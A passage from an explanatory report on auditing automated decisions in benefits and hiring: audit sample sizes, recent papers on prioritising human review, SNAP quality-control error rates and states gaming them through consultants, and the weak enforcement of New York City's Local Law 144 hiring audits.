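where p is the error rate it expects, m is the margin of error it will accept, and 1.96 is the figure for 95% confidence. For a 2% rate and a margin of half a percentage point, n is about 3,000. The number of decisions isn't in the formula, so it hardly matters how large the stream is. (A small stream needs somewhat fewer. For 10,000 decisions, about 2,300 would do.) Halving the margin to a quarter of a point takes four times as many cases, or about 12,000.

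At 20 minutes a case and £25 an hour, auditing 3,000 cases costs £25,000, or half the audit budget. The sample should include about 60 errors, and the rest of the budget can pay for finding their causes. If one faulty data field causes half of A's errors, about 30 of the 60 will come from it.

Big faults show up in much smaller samples. Michigan's MiDAS software got 85% of its own fraud findings wrong, so a reviewer who reread a random 100 of them in the first few months would almost certainly have found more than 70 errors with about a week's work.

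The people who check the sample need to be more accurate than ordinary reviewers. If they catch only 60% of errors, a 2% error rate will be measured as 1.2%. If they also mark 1% of correct decisions as wrong, the estimate rises to about 2.2%. That is close to the true rate, but nearly half of the "errors" are then correct decisions, and staff looking for causes will waste time on them. This is a reason to have two people label each case separately, as Meta sometimes does.

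Small groups need their own samples. Suppose 1% of the people in A have irregular pay and the system gets 20% of their cases wrong. A random sample of 3,000 cases will include about 30 of theirs, with perhaps six errors, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 37%. A separate sample of 400 cases from this group would narrow that range to about 16% to 24% and cost about £3,300 more. A separate Northern Irish sample in HMRC's pilot might have exposed the Dublin airport problem before the national rollout.

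A random sample measures the error rate but finds errors slowly. If the agency instead read the 3,000 cases that its software rated riskiest, and 30% of those were wrong, it would find 900 errors instead of 60. But using 30% as the error rate for A would overstate the harm fifteen times. The agency would also learn nothing about the cases that the software rated safe. Dutch benefit officials had this problem because they saw only flagged files. An agency needs both kinds of check, with the random ones serving partly to test whether its targeting works.

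### Spending a limited review budget

Several 2026 papers test ways to choose which cases people should review, but none uses records of the kind of decision made in the four fields.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of ordering the review queue. One puts the answers most likely to be wrong first. The other turns the cost rule into a ranking by scoring each answer as p × q × L / c, where p is the chance of an error, q is how easily a reviewer could correct it, L is how much the error matters, and c is the cost of the review.

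A test compared ordering the review queue by risk with ordering it by review value, using 720 answers to questions about financial documents and scientific claims, half of them deliberately made wrong. When reviewers could check 144 answers, almost every answer selected by either queue was wrong. But the source documents were sufficient to correct only about 43 of the errors in the risk queue, against about 102 in the review-value queue. Ordering by review value instead of risk cut the share of all wrong answers left uncorrected from 88% to 72%.

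However, the better queue left more of the serious errors unreviewed. Weighted by severity, the unreviewed share of error rose from 55% to 67%, because the queue favored errors that were easy to correct, such as wrong numbers, over harder ones, such as wrong conclusions. A benefits agency that ranked its cases this way might fix thousands of income figures and never reach a claimant it had wrongly accused of deceit. The researchers set the weights for severity and ease of correction by hand, and a fixed rule rather than a person decided whether a correction succeeded. When they reran the test with the ease-of-correction weights changed at random, the new ranking still performed better 84% of the time at the largest changes.

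*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a method meant to find the individual applicants whom a biased system has rejected unfairly. The method scores each applicant twice, the second time as if they belonged to the favoured group for sex, race and age. Anyone who fails the first time and passes the second counts as harmed.

In the main test, a simple model trained on US census records stood in for the hiring software, and an income above $50,000 stood in for being shortlisted. Of 14,653 decisions, 0.9% were harmful, or about 130 people. Reviewers who checked the 1% of decisions with the largest change in score would have found half of those people, and checking the top 5% would have found 55%. Checking the same number of decisions about members of the disadvantaged groups would have found only 6%. To find 80%, reviewers would have had to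 read 34% of all decisions.

An employer that can run this test on every applicant could more cheaply stop the software from using sex, race and age. That would help all 130 people without a reviewer. It wouldn't make the system fair, because education and working hours partly reproduce the same pattern. When Barach reversed every decision that the test had flagged, women's selection rate rose from 8% of men's to 45%, still far below the four-fifths warning line. Somebody has to decide whether working hours are a fair criterion, but only once, because that is a question about the rules.

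*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of checking rules instead of cases to donated kidneys. US organ organisations offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order of priority, and nearly 30% of recovered kidneys never reach anyone, often because the offers take too long. The researchers trained software to predict which kidneys would be hard to place, so that staff could consider offering those out of order. Allocating a kidney is far from a low-value decision, but the method would suit benefits decisions.

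The software uses explicit rules, such as "if the donor's kidney score is below one threshold and a blood test is above another, expect few to accept it". The rules settled 93.5% of the 21,574 test kidneys. The software gave no answer for the other 6.5% because the rules were too uncertain or contradicted each other. Doctors could review the 113 rules instead of the 21,574 kidneys. Reviewing the rules would take 113 hours at an hour each, compared with about 1,800 hours for the kidneys at five minutes each.

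No doctors have done this yet. The researchers had an AI agent compare the rules with medical literature it chose itself. The agent kept 62 rules, referred 43 to physicians and proposed reversing eight. Six of the eight concerned donors with sudden kidney damage. According to recent studies, these donors' kidneys may last as long as others do. A doctor reading one file at a time might well have followed the old practice.

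Checking the software's rules can't catch a mistyped blood test in one donor's record. It also works only if somebody can list those rules, which nobody can do for a large language model reading CVs.

Reviewers could also check less of each case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) splits the judging of a conference paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. In tests on up to 3,408 past submissions, an AI's scores on all ten aspects, plus human judgments on the right three, predicted the reviewers' average score almost as well as human judgments on all ten. The right three were those where human opinions varied in ways that the AI missed and that affected the result. A language model had extracted the human judgments from old reviews, so the match would probably be less close in practice.

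If this carried over to benefits, a reviewer might check only the two or three facts that usually decide a claim. If such a review cost £1.50 instead of £5 and still caught 60% of errors, it would be worthwhile in stream A if more than 2.5% of decisions were wrong. Stream A's actual error rate is 2%, close to but below that threshold.

### Quality control in US food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, has measured its errors by random sampling for decades. According to *SNAP Quality Control*, a guide from the US Department of Agriculture's Food and Nutrition Service, which runs the programme, states review about 50,000 cases a year in total. Reviewers interview the household and check its circumstances against other sources. The department then reviews about half of these cases again. States must repay households they find they have underpaid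 and recover overpayments.

USDA (2026) reports a national payment error rate of 10.62% for fiscal year 2025, or $10.1 billion, with overpayments and underpayments added together. To measure total harm, the two must be counted separately, because an underpayment leaves a family short of food, while an overpayment costs taxpayers money and hurts the family only if the state asks for it back.

SNAP has a separate sample for denied, terminated and suspended cases. USDA FNS's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports a 44.5% error rate among them for fiscal 2023. Many of these errors were faulty letters or missed deadlines, and the decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases. In fiscal 2024 the overall rate was 43.81%, and USDA FNS's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) lists state rates from 7.07% (South Dakota) to 82.30% (Georgia). Unemployment insurance has a similar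 programme, Benefit Accuracy Measurement, in which states check random samples of both paid and denied claims.

The US has had the kind of measurement that the total-harm view requires, and in food assistance it also has experience with tying money to the results. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger advocacy group, points out that the system's purpose under the 1977 law was to diagnose problems, not to punish states. Later, states with low or fast-improving rates earned bonuses and states with high rates paid penalties.

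USDA OIG's *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate* (2015) reports that all eight states in the audit used private consultants or special committees to argue away errors that their own reviewers had found. One reviewer reduced a $91 error to $74 by asking for more payslips than usual and averaging over a longer period. In another case, a committee cut a $164 error to $84, partly by asking the family about childcare costs that it had never reported. Nobody gave the same attention to cases that had looked correct, so the changes could only lower the error rate.

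In seven states, the reported rate fell by an average of 55% between the year before they hired a consultant and the year after. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38% to 1.11%. Four of the seven soon received bonuses totalling over $15 million. One state's programme director called the bias "an inevitable consequence of States competing against each other for bonus money".

The department objected that the inspector general had read only a small share of the sampled cases and hadn't considered other reasons for the fall in error rates. States may also have hired consultants after an unusually bad year, in which case the rate would probably have dropped a little anyway. But Wisconsin's 85% fall is hard to explain that way, and the consultants' own reports described the techniques. According to USDA FNS (2018), the department stopped reporting error rates for fiscal 2015 and 2016 while it examined the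 system in all 50 states.

Florida agreed to pay $17.5 million to settle allegations about its quality control, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Department of Children and Families Agrees to Pay $17.5 Million*. The Justice Department had already recovered over $36 million from five other states and a consulting firm.

The inspector general wanted the federal government or an independent contractor to do all the reviews, as an expert panel had recommended in 1987. States still do the first review, and from fiscal 2028 they will for the first time pay part of the benefits if their error rate is 6% or more. According to Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026), states will pay 5% of benefits for a rate from 6% to just under 8%, 10% for a rate from 8% to just under 10%, and 15% for a rate of 10% or more, and 35 states may have to pay.

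These samples are too small for such fine bands. States check about 1,000 cases a year on average, according to the National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways*. If a state's true rate is 7%, a sample of 1,000 will very probably show something between 5.4% and 8.6%, so the state might pay nothing, 5% or 10% of benefits by chance. The real rate measures dollars instead of cases, which probably makes it even less precise. For a state that pays out $2 billion in benefits, going from 9.9% to 10%, a difference of one case in a sample of 1,000, costs $100 million a year.

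Oddly, a state whose 2025 error rate was above 13.32% pays nothing until fiscal 2029, a year later than a state at 13%. Congress also halved the federal share of states' administrative costs, which leaves states less money for reducing errors.

APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, explains in *What to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026) that denied applications don't count towards the payment error rate. If a state pays an ineligible family, the whole payment counts against it, but wrongly refusing an eligible family doesn't affect the rate. A state under pressure can therefore lower its rate by asking for more documents and refusing anyone who doesn't send them. The first results that fully reflect the new rules aren't out, so there is no evidence yet of how many states will do this. The refusal error rates would be the place to look for it.

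An older rule for penalties seems better designed. A state that owed money could settle by spending half of it on fixing the causes of its errors, with the other half held back in case the errors continued. The state still had a reason to make its error rate look low, but much of the money it stood to lose would have gone toward actually lowering the rate.

### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool. It is probably the best-known audit law for automated decisions, but its audits provide very little of the information needed to measure total harm.

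*Null Compliance* (2024) explains that the audits measure only disparate impact, meaning differences in selection rates, and only by race and gender. They don't cover age, which is the basis of the collective action against Workday, and they don't measure errors. If a tool wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants in every group, and the groups were equally qualified, its selection rates would be equal and it would pass with a perfect score.

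Few employers have published an audit. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes another search, of 267 employers, that found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may not use a tool that the law covers, but outsiders can't tell because each employer decides for itself whether it does.

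Most of the published audits showed no problem under the four-fifths rule. The researchers thought employers were probably withholding audits that showed bias, because publishing one could help somebody sue, and a company's lawyers might prefer to risk breaking the audit law. If so, an average of the published audits would be no more useful than a sample of removals chosen by the platform.

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, between July 2023 and June 2025. The December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city's consumer and worker protection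 department had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The department had particular trouble when an employer hadn't disclosed that it used AI or hadn't posted an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

A law that relies on employers to identify themselves is likely to fail this way. The city could instead pick 200 employers at random each year and ask for their software contracts and screening records. If 40% weren't complying, the sample would usually show a rate between about 33% and 47%, and every employer would know it could be picked.

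### Where the estimate can mislead

The £100 cost assigned to an error in stream A is a judgement, but the choice of oversight often doesn't depend much on the exact figure. The £50,000 audit prevents 10,000 errors, so it is worth paying for if each error costs more than £5. Reviewing every case in A is worth paying for only if each error costs more than about £417. Anywhere between those figures, the agency should audit A but not review every case, so the choice is the same whether an error costs £80 or £150.

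The estimated loss per error matters more when many systems compete for the same auditors. If the loss in A were £40, A would do £800,000 of harm and rank below B. An agency that wanted to keep auditors away from a system could therefore understate the loss. If it counted only its own loss, which was £5 per error in the earlier example, the audit would only break even. It is safer for a legislature or an outside auditor to set standard values, say for a week without a payment, and apply them to every agency.

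The definition of an error affects the measured total. In 2012 the US food assistance programme raised the smallest error it counted from $25 to $50 a month. The error rate then left out a household underpaid by $40 a month, even though it lost $480 over a year. Congress later lowered the limit to $37 and tied it to food costs. Leaving out small errors saves reviewers some work, but a count of total harm is meant to include them.

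A sample can also miss errors that leave no trace in the file. In food assistance, reviewers interview families who receive benefits, but for refusals, federal regulations (eCFR) have them check whether documents in the case record support the reason given. If the office lost a claimant's payslips and then refused her for not sending them, the record supports the refusal. Agencies could learn how often this happens by phoning a few hundred people from the sample of refusals. These calls would still miss people who gave up halfway through the form. In hiring, the file can't show who would have been good at the job, so the employer would have to interview a random 50 or so of the people its software had rejected.

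An audit sample can miss rare but severe losses. Suppose one in 10,000 of A's errors leads to an eviction or a missed course of medicine that costs the person £200,000. A makes 20,000 errors a year, so this happens about twice and accounts for £400,000 of A's £2 million total annual loss. A sample of 3,000 decisions contains about 60 errors and has a 0.6% chance of including one of these cases, so the audit's estimate of the average loss will almost certainly be about £80 instead of £100.

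Appeals, complaints and calls from charities are a better source for such cases, because the people affected, or somebody who knows them, will often report the harm. Once the agency knows who is at risk, it can move them out of A. If it could identify 5,000 people with no savings or with urgent medical needs, and both disasters fell among them, reviewing those cases would cost £25,000 and prevent £240,000 of harm on average. People who object to adding up small losses might still want these 5,000 cases reviewed, regardless of the totals.

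A sample of decisions also doesn't show whether errors are correlated. Suppose A's million decisions concern 100,000 people, ten each. If the 20,000 errors are spread at random, about 18% of people suffer at least one and very few suffer more than two. But the same number of errors would occur if 2% of people had a faulty record and got ten wrong decisions out of ten. The error rate is 2% either way, and 3,000 decisions drawn from the whole stream would look almost the same.

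The agency could instead sample 300 people and check all ten decisions about each. It would read the same 3,000 files and find about 60 errors. If those errors affected about 55 people, they would be scattered, but if they affected only six, somebody should look at those six people's records that afternoon. In that case, the agency's estimate of the overall error rate would be less precise, between about 1% and 4% instead of within half a point, but it would know whom to pay back.
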